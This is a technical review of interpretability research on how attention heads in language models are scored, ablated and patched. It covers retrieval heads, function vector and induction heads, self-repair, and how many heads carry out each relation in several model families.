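Removing random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. In the other models, removing the top 50 LOCOS heads also brought ROUGE-L close to zero, except in Qwen3-32B, where it fell to 0.077.

The random heads were not matched by layer, and the top LOCOS heads in Qwen3 are in the last layers, so some of the damage may come from disturbing late layers in general. That is unlikely to explain a drop as large as the one in Qwen3-8B.

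"Removing" a head has an unusual meaning here. Gema and colleagues replace the head's query with an average query, so that where it attends no longer depends on what the model is looking for. The OV matrix still processes whatever the head reads. (Their notes on the software describe setting the queries to zero instead, which would spread the attention evenly.)

### Why token matching misses these heads

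Gema and colleagues found that the best head averages 0.97 on Wu and colleagues' score in ordinary needle tests, while the best head on NoLiMa averages 0.03. They attribute the drop to how NoLiMa's questions are asked, because the token a head attends to is rarely the one the model writes.

Part of the fall may come from how the score is calculated. Wu and colleagues divide the number of tokens a head copies by the length of the needle, which makes sense when the model has to repeat the whole needle. A NoLiMa answer has only two to five tokens. If Gema and colleagues also divided by needle length, a head that perfectly copied a two-token answer from a 12-token needle would score 0.17.

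To find out what the OV matrix adds, Gema and colleagues tried a version of LOCOS that uses only attention. It compares the needle with the rest of the text in the same way but replaces each contribution with the attention weight. The two versions would agree if a head wrote equally strongly toward the answer from every position.

In Qwen3-8B, removing the 50 heads with the highest attention-only scores lowered ROUGE-L to 0.148, compared with 0.292 for the better of the two lists made with Wu and colleagues' score. About half of LOCOS's advantage in this model therefore comes from dropping the token match and comparing the needle with its surroundings, and the rest comes from looking at what the heads write.

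The benefit of including the OV matrix varies by model. Removing 50 heads from Qwen3-32B reduced ROUGE-L to 0.077 when LOCOS chose the heads and to 0.346 when the attention-only version did. LOCOS also did better on Gemma-3-12B, and the two were about equal on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1. On Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only version did better once enough heads were removed. After 20 removals, ROUGE-L was 0.118 with its heads and 0.369 with those LOCOS chose. Gema and colleagues conclude that the OV matrix mainly makes the method more reliable, which seems fair, since only LOCOS caused severe damage in all six models.

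Zhang and colleagues score heads by their total attention to the evidence and need no token match, so the objection to Wu and colleagues' score doesn't apply to theirs. Gema and colleagues did not include Zhang and colleagues' score in their comparison, so these results don't show that all earlier detectors miss non-literal retrieval heads. The attention-only version of LOCOS is the nearest substitute, and it found many of the heads that matter.

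Weighting a head's contribution by other measures of its importance has not clearly helped either. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied a classifier that detects prompt injection, meaning text written to manipulate a language model. They multiplied each head's direct effect on the decision by its share of the residual stream. Removing the six heads with the highest weighted scores on detected attacks lowered the classifier's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, by 0.014, compared with 0.009 for heads chosen by direct effect alone. When heads were chosen by their scores on harmless prompts, F1 fell by 0.009 with the weighting and 0.015 without it.

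### The circularity objection

LOCOS selects heads that raise the logit of the right answer, so removing them might lower that logit whether or not they retrieve anything. Gema and colleagues raise this objection themselves and test it by removing the 50 lowest-scoring heads, which have negative scores in every model. They think these heads add a great deal to the right answer, but mostly from outside the needle. If the objection were correct, removing them should also ruin the answers, but it did no more harm than removing random heads.

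This reply is weakened by suppression heads, which lower the answer's logit when they read the needle and can also get negative scores. With a 12-token needle in 3,000 tokens, a suppression head that contributes −1 to the logit from the needle scores −1. A head that contributes only from outside the needle would have to add 249 to get the same score. The bottom 50 may therefore include many suppression heads, and there is no reason to expect that removing them would make answers worse.

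The method of removal adds to the problem, because a head that draws its contribution from across the text may keep much of it when its attention becomes less selective. A stronger test would replace the whole output of heads that add as much to the answer as the top LOCOS heads do, but draw that contribution from outside the needle.

Tasks that require no retrieval are a better test of whether the top heads raise the logit of any right answer. If they do, removing them should also lower the model's accuracy when it answers from memory. Gema and colleagues tested the model without these heads on naming the country a city belongs to, 100 popular general-knowledge questions, and simple addition and subtraction. Accuracy stayed near its original level.

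They summarise the results in a dissociation score:

dissociation = (relative fall in ROUGE-L on NoLiMa) − (relative fall in average accuracy on the other tasks)

If ROUGE-L fell from 0.40 to 0.10 and accuracy from 0.80 to 0.76, the score would be 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70. A score of 1 would mean that the model had lost all ability to retrieve and nothing else. LOCOS reached the highest peak score in all six models. This partly repeats the earlier result, because a list that does little damage on NoLiMa cannot reach a high dissociation score. The other tasks use short questions, so they don't show whether the model can still use a long text for anything other than finding a fact.

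### Literal retrieval and other long texts

When Gema and colleagues removed the same heads and gave the models ordinary needle tests, performance fell in five of the six models, and in every model it fell more slowly than on NoLiMa. Many of the top LOCOS heads therefore seem to contribute to both literal and non-literal retrieval.

The steeper fall on NoLiMa is some evidence that the list includes heads specialised in non-literal retrieval, but there are other explanations. Gema and colleagues chose the heads for their contributions on NoLiMa, so one would expect more damage there. NoLiMa is also hard (the intact Qwen3-8B scores only 0.401), and a model may fail a hard task after less damage than an easy one. Choosing heads by LOCOS on ordinary needles and then testing them on both benchmarks would help separate these explanations.

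Two other benchmarks test whether the heads matter beyond needle tests. MuSiQue questions require facts from several paragraphs. The BABILong tasks include questions such as where a football is after several people have carried it around a house, in a text that mentions each room many times. In Qwen3-8B, removing the top 50 LOCOS heads lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong.

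The other models gave mixed results. Removing LOCOS heads lowered accuracy the most in six of the 12 combinations of six models and two benchmarks. It lowered accuracy by at least 0.10 in eight combinations, while removing random heads changed it by no more than 0.05 in 11. On MuSiQue, removing the heads chosen by Wu and colleagues' score lowered accuracy more than removing LOCOS heads in both Gemma-3 models and OLMo-3.1. On BABILong, removing Wu and colleagues' heads slightly raised accuracy in three models, whereas removing LOCOS heads lowered it in all six. A MuSiQue question may need both literal and non-literal retrieval, which would explain why neither score is always better.

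### The direct-path assumption

Like MAPS, direct logit attribution assumes that no later layer acts on a head's output (the direct-path assumption). But later heads and MLPs can strengthen the output, cancel it or turn it into something else.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case of cancellation in a four-layer model. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 together wrote the reverse of about 91% of what head 0.2 had written. Direct logit attribution still credited head 0.2 with its original output. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the head seemed to help the model choose "bottom" over "top". But when Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its measured contribution stayed the same, so the head could not have been using the sentence to choose the word.

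The background subtraction in LOCOS should catch a head like this one, which appears to favour the same word whatever it reads. The subtraction wouldn't help if later layers erased information that a head had taken specifically from the needle.

Outputs from early layers are the least likely to reach the end unchanged. In a 12-layer model that Oskin trained, a vector written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction at the output, while one written in the last third of the model kept up to eight tenths. Contributions also largely cancel each other out. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour. Oskin counted MLP units and parts of heads rather than whole heads, but this is still a reason not to treat one large positive contribution as decisive.

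LOCOS may therefore favour late layers because its measurements are more accurate there. Heads in many models also share key and value weights, as Tan and colleagues point out, so heads in the same group get related scores. Gema and colleagues averaged the scores within each group and listed the top ten groups in each model. In Qwen3-8B, all ten were in layers 29 to 34 of 36, and the two larger Qwen3 models were similar. In Gemma-3-12B, the top ten ranged from layer 0 to layer 47 of 48, so the concentration in late layers is not universal.

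To check for bias, Gema and colleagues used a tuned lens, which applies a learned linear map at each layer. Elhelo and Geva propose adding the same kind of map to MAPS. In Gemma-3-27B, most high-scoring heads were still in layers 35 to 60, but two heads in layer 11 joined the list. The correction closed much of the gap with the attention-only version when they removed many heads, but it made the choice of the first few to remove worse, so it did not fully explain why the attention-only version had done better on this model. A linear map can't reveal a head whose output supports the answer only after an MLP has transformed it.

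LOCOS was compared with activation patching in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Patching swaps in one head's output from another run and measures the change in the answer. It does not depend on a direct path to the output, and most of its top heads were also in late layers. This makes it less likely that the late concentration in Qwen3-8B is only a product of the direct-path assumption. But the two methods' top ten heads had only two in common in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B.

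Both lists could contain useful heads. If several heads supply the same information, changing one may have little effect, so patching would give each a low score even though removing them together ruins the answer. LOCOS would give them all high scores. It could also give a high score to a head whose output later layers cancel. Gema and colleagues could not tell which explanation applies to the heads in layer 0 of Gemma-3-12B, which only LOCOS ranked highly. They recommend reading the LOCOS list as a group of heads that matter together, so a high score for one head does not by itself show that the model depends on it.

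## Scoring heads by intervening on them

Unlike direct logit attribution, intervening on a head also measures its effect through later layers, because those layers run on the changed output.

### Patching one head

Activation patching replaces a head's output in one run with its output from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". To test one head, a researcher does the following:

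1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save the head's output.
2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the head's output with the saved one.
3. Compare the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" with those from the normal Colosseum run.

Suppose "Rome" leads "Paris" by 4 in the normal Colosseum run and trails it by 4 in the Louvre run. If the patch cuts the lead from 4 to 2, it has produced 2 of the 8 points of difference between the runs, so the head's effect is 25%. Repeating this for every head gives each one a score.

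Both prompts are English statements about where a landmark is, so the patch changes only the head's information about the landmark. Ablation is less specific, because it also removes any information the head carries about the language or the kind of question. To find heads that carry information about the language, the researcher could patch from "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead.

The patch in this example puts wrong information into a good run, which tests whether the model needs what the head supplies. Putting the Colosseum output into the Louvre run tests whether the head's output is enough to bring back "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions can disagree when heads work together:

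| How two heads supply the landmark | Corrupting one head in a good run | Restoring one head in a bad run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | No effect | The answer recovers |
| The model needs both | The answer breaks | No effect |

The result also depends on how the researcher makes the corrupted run. Some early studies added random noise to the word embeddings, but with slightly less noise the model could still find the right answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the corruption method and the metric can both change which components seem to matter, and recommended replacing words instead of adding noise.

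### The function vector score

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a model will usually continue with "slow". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, used patching to find the heads that carry information about which task the examples show. They scored each head as follows:

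1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples of the task, and average the head's output at the last token.
2. Take another prompt and shuffle the answers in its examples, so that "hot" might go with "small". Record the probability of the right answer to the final question.
3. Run the shuffled prompt again with the head's output replaced by the average, and record the probability again.

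function vector score = P(right answer, with the average inserted) − P(right answer, without it)

If the probability of "slow" rises from 0.10 to 0.16, the score on that prompt is 0.06. The head's final score is the average over many prompts and tasks.

The prompts in step 1 end in different words, so averaging over their runs removes most of what is specific to one question and keeps what the runs share, which is mainly the task. A head that turns "France" into "Paris" may therefore not score well, because its average output over many countries would favour capitals in general rather than the right one. The function vector score is meant to find heads that indicate which operation to apply, whereas MAPS is meant to find heads that apply an operation to a particular word.

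Todd and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring of GPT-J's 448 heads and added up their average outputs for a task to get what they call a function vector. They then gave the model questions with no examples and added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B, where they summed the outputs of 100 heads, it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the models answered correctly when given ten proper examples.

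Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers later layers to compute the answer, such as the opposite of "fast", rather than supplying it directly.

### Induction heads and function vector heads

Researchers had proposed both induction heads and function vector heads as the explanation for in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two in 12 models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. They computed each head's induction score from its attention on repeated random tokens, and its function vector score from few-shot prompts with ten examples each. They selected the top 2% of heads by each score.

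The two lists had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by between 5% and 15% in the other five. The top 2% of Pythia 6.9B is 20 heads, so a 5% overlap would be a single head. Two random lists of 20 from its 1,024 heads would share 0.4 heads on average, so no overlap is about what chance would produce. The smallest Pythia model has 48 heads, so each list contains only one.

In the full rankings, however, the top function vector heads in most of the models were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors. If the scores were unrelated, both groups would be near the 50th percentile. A 2% cutoff makes the two kinds of head look separate even though their scores are correlated.

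### Ablation with exclusion

This correlation makes ordinary ablation hard to interpret. If researchers remove the top 10% of heads by induction score, they also remove many of the best function vector heads. Accuracy may then fall because the model has lost either ability.

Yin and Steinhardt dealt with this by "exclusion". When they removed induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by function vector score and moved on to the next in the ranking. When they removed function vector heads, they likewise skipped the top 2% by induction score. They removed between 1% and 20% of a model's heads by replacing each head's output with its average over the tasks. To avoid testing heads on the tasks used to select them, they computed function vector scores on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others.

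| Heads removed | Effect on few-shot accuracy without exclusion | Effect with exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Larger than for random heads, and close to that for function vector heads once many are gone | About the same as for random heads in models above 1 billion parameters |
| Function vector heads | The largest fall | Still a large fall |

Earlier researchers credited induction heads with in-context learning because removing them lowered few-shot accuracy. The comparison suggests most of that drop came from heads that rank high on both scores. Model size also played a part, because some of the earlier work used small models. The two kinds of head had similar effects on accuracy in Pythia 70M, and the gap widened as models got larger.

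The comparison favours function vector heads in one respect, because their score already measures an effect on few-shot answers, whereas the induction score measures attention on random tokens. Using separate tasks for testing reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. Ranking the induction heads by the effect of patching them would make the comparison fairer.

Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through training, at eight checkpoints in each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function vector heads began with induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads, but these scores fell as their function vector scores rose. No head made the opposite change. Yin and Steinhardt tentatively favor the explanation that learning induction helps the model learn the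 more complex function vector mechanism.

They also consider that these heads may do both jobs, and that their induction scores may fall only because their attention is divided among more purposes. They counter that removing function vector heads without significant induction scores still does a lot of damage. But they exclude only the top 2% of induction heads from removal, so a head at the 92nd percentile for induction still counts as lacking a significant induction score. Excluding the top 10% or 20% would be a stronger test.

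### Few-shot accuracy or token-loss difference

Yin and Steinhardt think the main reason for the disagreement with earlier work is the way researchers measured in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues didn't use few-shot tasks. They measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt call this the token-loss difference:

token-loss difference = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

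The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Yin and Steinhardt computed the difference in loss on 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large public collection of text used to train language models. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed this difference more than removing function vector heads did, even with exclusion, though the gap shrank in larger models. But removing function vector heads had the larger effect on few-shot accuracy.

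When a metric is the difference between two losses, removing heads that matter to the model's predictions can leave it unchanged. Suppose the metric is the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, and these losses are 3.0 and 2.6, a difference of 0.4. Removing one group of heads raises both losses by 0.3, so the difference is still 0.4. Removing another group raises only the later loss, by 0.2, so the difference falls to 0.2, even though this group matters less to the model's predictions.

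Measurements at each position fit this explanation. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) removed 9% of heads, with exclusion, from three models: a standard one, one that gained layers during training, and one that runs some of its layers more than once. It recorded the loss throughout texts of 4,096 tokens. The damage from removing function vector heads largely levelled off after the early tokens, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. In the last two models, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads for predicting late tokens. On few-shot tasks, removing function vector heads did more harm in all three models.

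The claim that induction heads "drive in-context learning" can therefore be true by one definition and false by the other, so it makes sense for a map to record the metric next to each score.

### Removing heads in random groups

Testing heads one at a time is slow, because each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1 8B needs its own evaluation on a full set of questions. A greedy search is slower still, because it removes the most important head, retests all the others, and repeats. Finding five heads this way takes about 5,120 evaluations.

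In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) remove a random group of heads in each evaluation, then work out which heads caused the drops in accuracy. Suppose a model has six heads and is 80% accurate when intact.

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50% |
| A, D, E | 79% |
| B, D, F | 51% |
| C, E, F | 80% |

Head B is the only one missing from both of the bad runs, so removing it probably costs about 30 points. Four evaluations were enough for six heads. In general, the method assumes that the effects of removing heads add up:

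accuracy in a run ≈ baseline + sum of the effects of the heads removed in that run

Bair and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 8B on school maths problems, removing about 2% of its 1,024 heads in each of 100 runs, so each head was missing from about two runs. With fewer runs than heads, infinitely many sets of head effects would fit the data. The Lasso, a form of regression, picks one by penalising the total size of the effects, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The estimates are good if only a few heads matter and they don't interact much.

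The table compares the searches on this model by how much performance fell after removing the five heads each one found. The falls are in percentage points, except for swearing, where they are the percentage reduction in swear words.

| Capability | Greedy search, 5,120 evaluations | One head at a time, 1,024 evaluations | Random groups | Evaluations for random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 100 |
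| Writing code | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 | 200 |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 | 200 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 | 100 |

The figure for maths comes from a run with a larger fall than average. Over three repetitions with different random seeds, maths accuracy fell by an average of 40.6 points, still far more than the 6.0 points for five random heads. Accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by only 1.0 point on average.

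The evaluation counts leave out the evaluations needed to choose settings. Bair and colleagues recommend starting with 100, 200 and 300 runs, each at three different group sizes. Trying every combination would take 1,800 evaluations, or 900 if the smaller sets reuse runs from the larger ones. Testing every head once takes 1,024. Anyone who already knows which settings work would still save evaluations, but a first search on a new model could take nearly as many as testing every head once.

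The method also finds the top few heads much more reliably than the rest. With 100 evaluations, it found on average half of the top two maths heads, as ranked by the one-at-a-time search, but only a fifth of the top ten. With 300 evaluations, it found 67% and 27%. Bair and colleagues explain that most of the damage comes from removing two heads, 16.21 and 15.13, which alone lowers accuracy by 35 points. Earlier work on arithmetic had identified both, and found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Testing random groups can find heads like these with few evaluations, but mapping an operation requires a usable score for every head, and this method sets most scores to zero by design.

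### Using gradients to make a shortlist

In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed in another way. They study words whose translation depends on an earlier sentence. For example, English "it" becomes "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on the gender of the noun it refers to.

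The intervention changes where a head attends by forcing it to put 99% of one chosen word's attention on another word, such as the pronoun's attention on the noun. If the model then prefers the right translation more often, this shows that the head could help by attending there, whether or not it normally does. MAPS similarly assumes that a head gives all its attention to the source word, but here later layers process the result.

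They consider ten links between words, such as pronoun to noun in the English text or in the translation. EuroLLM 9B has 1,344 heads, so a full search would take 13,440 evaluations. Instead, Maka and colleagues first compute gradients. A gradient is a slope, in this case how fast a loss would fall if a given attention weight rose slightly. The standard algorithm for training neural networks, backpropagation, finds the slopes for all heads and all links together. Their loss is

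loss = max(0, P(most likely wrong word) − P(right word))

This is zero whenever the model already prefers the right word, so only its mistakes count. They average the slopes over many examples and run the full intervention only on the 3% of head-and-link pairs with the steepest average slopes. For EuroLLM 9B on one German test set, they put the total at 175 GPU hours, 97% less than the 5,824 for the full search.

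The shortlist was checked against full searches on three smaller models and, on EuroLLM 9B, against a search limited to five links. Average precision, which is 1 if every pair that helps is ranked above every pair that doesn't, was between 0.45 and 0.68 in seven tests. With a more common loss, based only on the probability of the right word, it was below 0.04 in six of the seven. Most of the improvement comes from comparing the right word with the wrong ones, since a version that did this but also counted the model's correct answers reached 0.37 to 0.62.

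An average precision of about 0.5 means that many useless pairs rank high. This is acceptable for a shortlist that researchers will test anyway, since missing useful pairs would be worse. Maka and colleagues also tried the method on sentences of the Mary and John type, with a loss based on log probabilities. The top 3% of pairs included all 37 that raised the right name's lead by more than 0.60.

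The slopes are less reliable for single examples. When Maka and colleagues raised a head's attention from 1% to 99% in steps, the slope on an individual example sometimes changed sign, though the average over the dataset changed steadily. Unlike the random-group method, this method also requires the researcher to name the two words in advance.

Some heads in EuroLLM 1.7B attended strongly to the expected word, but setting that attention to any level between 1% and 99% made no significant difference. Maka and colleagues suspect that other heads attending to the same words make up for the change. Intervening on those heads together would test this.

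### When the rest of the model compensates

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave the first general evidence of compensation. When they disabled one attention layer of a language model as it recalled facts, another layer changed its output to make up for part of the loss. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, later layers restored about 70% of what the removed part had added to the logit. An intervention would then show only about 30% of that part's contribution.

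Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect with single heads and ordinary text. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, and measured

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and replacing the head's output lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers have found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families. For a single head, it ranged from almost absent on some tokens to so strong on others that replacing the head's output raised the correct token's logit.

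Compensation has several causes, some of which don't involve other heads. Removing a head usually makes the final vector shorter, and the normalisation step then scales up everything that remains. By Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate, this alone can make up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Some MLP neurons normally cancel part of a head's output, and they cancel less once the head is removed. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for head 30.8 made up for at least 10% of its effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Suppression heads can also cancel less after a removal. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that two of these heads in GPT-2 small account for 39% of the compensation when the three main name-copying heads are removed. Backup heads also compensate by starting to copy the name themselves.

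The way researchers remove a head affects how much the normalisation step compensates. Rushing and Nanda examined the tokens on which one head in Pythia-160M contributed most. The step amplified the remaining logits on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with output from unrelated text, 99% when they used an average and 100% when they used zeros. They advise against zeros, which Elhelo and Geva used. Bair and colleagues also used zeros, but switching to averages made little difference for the maths heads. Accuracy fell by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with averages.

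Rushing and Nanda think partial compensation does limited harm to circuit studies, because a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out. Partial compensation is a bigger problem for maps that use a threshold, since heads near the threshold may pass or fail depending on how well the model compensates for each one.

Compensation could also have led Yin and Steinhardt to underestimate the importance of induction heads. Rushing and Nanda report that induction heads don't seem to be among those that models compensate for, but they call the observation anecdotal.

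Heads with opposing effects can mask each other even without compensation. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) studied three Pythia models that had to infer a hidden rule from four labelled examples and choose between two answers. Among the heads that responded to the labels, some supported the right answer ("writers") and others suppressed it ("cancellers"). On one task in Pythia-410M, removing the writers lowered the right answer's log-probability lead by 0.25, and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups left the lead unchanged, so testing only the combined group would have missed both effects.

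Removing the cancellers improved accuracy in all six combinations of task and model, by 2.4 to 6.8 points. In the Pythia-410M example, though, the model could hardly do the task before the removal. Its accuracy was 54.6%, where guessing would give 50%, and it rose only to 61.4%. Wang also selected heads by their direct contribution to the logits, not by the function vector score, so the same split may not exist among the heads that Todd and colleagues found.

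### Serving a task and carrying out an operation

Removing some heads does great damage because the model relies on them for nearly every task. Bair and colleagues found such heads in the first two layers of all three Llama models and two of the three Qwen models they tested. Removing head 1.29 from Llama-3.1 8B lowered average accuracy on maths by 81 points, on code by 63 and on general benchmarks by 38. Without this head, the model repeated a single sentence in its maths answers, and in one coding test it answered every request with the same function for checking prime numbers. If the researchers had tested only maths, head 1.29 would have looked like the best maths head in the model. They screened out such heads by also measuring accuracy on unrelated tasks.

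A head can also serve a format shared by several tasks. In the two smaller Llama models, removing one head reduced accuracy to about chance on both a general-knowledge test and a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, while other abilities survived. Both tests use multiple-choice questions about facts, and Bair and colleagues suggest that the head handles this kind of question rather than any of the subjects. Detecting this requires control tasks in the same format.

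Even when removing heads damages only one task, the heads responsible can have quite different functions. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) studied single-word translation in Llama models. Removing function vector heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing concept induction heads, which copy a word's meaning instead of the word itself. However, patching function vector heads from one translation prompt into another could switch the output to a different language, while patching concept induction heads switched it to a word with a different meaning. The model needs both groups to translate, so removing either one lowers accuracy.

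Several heads may also share one operation. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts in which the answer to every example sum is one too high, so the model has to add one to the true result. A group of heads writes this "+1" at the equals sign. The study added each head's output to the model separately and recorded how the scores of the possible answers changed for each input digit. Each head supplied a different piece of the function, and only their combined output added one. A search for a single head that adds one could therefore miss all of them.

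## How many heads carry out an operation and where they lie

Elhelo and Geva used MAPS to count the heads that carry out each of their 20 relations in six models. In GPT-2 xl, several relations have dozens of heads each. The table shows how many heads reach the 15% threshold for seven relations and, in brackets, the highest static score of any head. The paper gives no exact top scores for Phi-2.

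| Relation | GPT-2 xl (1,200 heads) | Phi-2 (1,024) | Pythia 6.9B (1,024) | Pythia 12B (1,440) | Llama-3.1 8B (1,024) | Llama-3.1 70B (5,120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 71 (0.92) | 25 | 27 (0.96) | 23 (0.65) | 3 (0.71) | 14 (0.83) |
| Country to capital | 60 (0.98) | 17 | 26 (0.97) | 31 (0.97) | 5 (0.49) | 26 (0.87) |
| Adjective to comparative | 45 (0.88) | 47 | 27 (0.77) | 28 (0.95) | 8 (0.60) | 25 (0.57) |
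| Copying | 35 (0.52) | 15 | 11 (0.53) | 9 (0.42) | 2 (0.18) | 1 (0.22) |
| Word to antonym | 12 (0.38) | 15 | 11 (0.64) | 15 (0.60) | 5 (0.37) | 11 (0.62) |
| Word to first letter | 4 (0.32) | 5 | 13 (0.67) | 13 (0.75) | 15 (0.89) | 19 (0.95) |
| Word to homophone | 0 (0.02) | 0 | 0 (0.05) | 0 (0.07) | 0 (0.08) | 2 (0.16) |

Models with similar numbers of heads for an operation can differ greatly in how strong those heads are. GPT-2 xl has 12 heads for antonyms and Pythia 6.9B has 11, but the best head gets 38% of the antonyms in GPT-2 xl and 64% in Pythia. Llama-3.1 8B has only three heads for copying names, yet one of them copies 71% of the names on the list.

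### A gradient of scores

Elhelo and Geva found that for most relations, heads' scores are spread over a wide range, with no clear gap between heads that carry out the relation and heads that don't. They point out that this matters for locating or editing a kind of knowledge in a model, since many components hold it to different degrees.

Some counts would change if a head had one more or one fewer hit. Llama's list of homophones has 103 pairs, so a head needs 16 hits to reach 15%. The best score in the 70B model, 0.16, corresponds to exactly 16 hits, so both heads counted there only just pass. If each had one fewer hit, no model would have a head for homophones. Llama-3.1 8B has no head for object to superclass (such as "tiger" to "animal"), but its best head got nine of the 62 pairs and needed ten.

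For many relations, Elhelo and Geva removed every head with a score above zero, so their experiments show how far the gradient extends below the threshold.

| Relation | Llama-3.1 8B, above zero | Llama-3.1 8B, 15% or more | Llama-3.1 70B, above zero | Llama-3.1 70B, 15% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 70 | 3 | 205 | 14 |
| Country to capital | 19 | 5 | 118 | 26 |
| Country to language | 30 | 5 | 133 | 28 |
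| Object to superclass | 34 | 0 | 119 | 13 |
| Noun to pronoun | 35 | 8 | 154 | 12 |

Counting every head above zero would be no better, because a single lucky hit puts a head above zero. With 45 countries and a one in 5,200 chance of a hit for each, about 44 of the 5,120 heads in the 70B model would get at least one capital right if hits were random and independent. Real hits come in clumps, which lowers that number, but some of the 118 heads above zero probably got there by chance.

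A much stricter cutoff leaves far fewer heads. *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) scored the heads of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads images as well as text, on eight functions such as mathematical reasoning. Fewer than 7% of the heads had an accuracy above 0.9, and the study concludes that only a small subset of heads contributes meaningfully. In GPT-2 xl, 250 of the 1,200 heads, or 21%, pass the MAPS threshold for at least one relation. If MAPS also used a cutoff of 0.9, only three of that model's 18 relations would have any heads. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025), which maps eight reasoning functions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and also finds them sparse, sorts the heads by importance and cuts the list where the curve bends, so its cutoff differs between functions. The three studies also measure different things, so their counts are weak evidence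 of whether operations are concentrated in a few heads or spread over many.

### Which comparisons between models hold

The two Pythia models are the easiest to compare because Elhelo and Geva used the same word lists, k and treatment of the embeddings for both. The 12B model has 41% more heads than the 6.9B model but similar numbers of relation heads. It has 31 for capitals, 23 for names and 13 for first letters, compared with 26, 27 and 13 in the 6.9B model.

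GPT-2 xl and Phi-2 also share word lists and settings. GPT-2 xl has more than three times as many heads as Phi-2 for capitals and nearly three times as many for names, but slightly fewer for comparatives. A slightly different threshold probably wouldn't close the gaps for capitals and names. Elhelo and Geva don't explain these gaps.

In both the 8B and 70B Llama models, 0.5% of heads pass the test for capitals, which suggests that the number of passing heads grows in proportion to the total number of heads. But the 8B model's score includes the first MLP and the 70B model's doesn't, so the match may be a coincidence.

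Comparisons between Llama and the other families are even less reliable, because both the lists and k differ. Llama may have low counts for ordinary copying because its vocabulary contains many variants of common words and k is only 3 for this relation. Names have fewer variants, and Llama's best name-copying heads score much higher. But vocabulary can't explain all the differences. Llama has the highest scores of all for first letters, and Pythia also scores far higher than GPT-2 xl on that relation with the same k.

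### Why relation heads lie in the middle and upper layers

In all six models, most of the heads that pass the test for at least one relation are in the middle and upper layers. Early heads may implement fewer relations, or vocabulary projection may fail to detect the ones they implement. Elhelo and Geva favour the second explanation.

Early heads matter, since they include the ones that Bair and colleagues found essential for nearly every task. But not all of their work involves relations between words. One of these heads, 0.31 in Llama-3.1 8B, attends overwhelmingly to the marker at the start of the text, and Bair and colleagues suggest that it may help create the attention sink there. Because it attends to almost nothing else, it can't be turning countries into capitals, whatever form its output takes.

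Other early heads produce output that later heads use. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the weights of heads in GPT-2 small and found that head 4.7 is a hub. The directions it writes along overlap strongly with those that many later heads use to compute their keys, which help determine where those heads attend. MAPS could easily miss such a head's contribution, although the overlap doesn't show that head 4.7 carries out any of the 20 relations.

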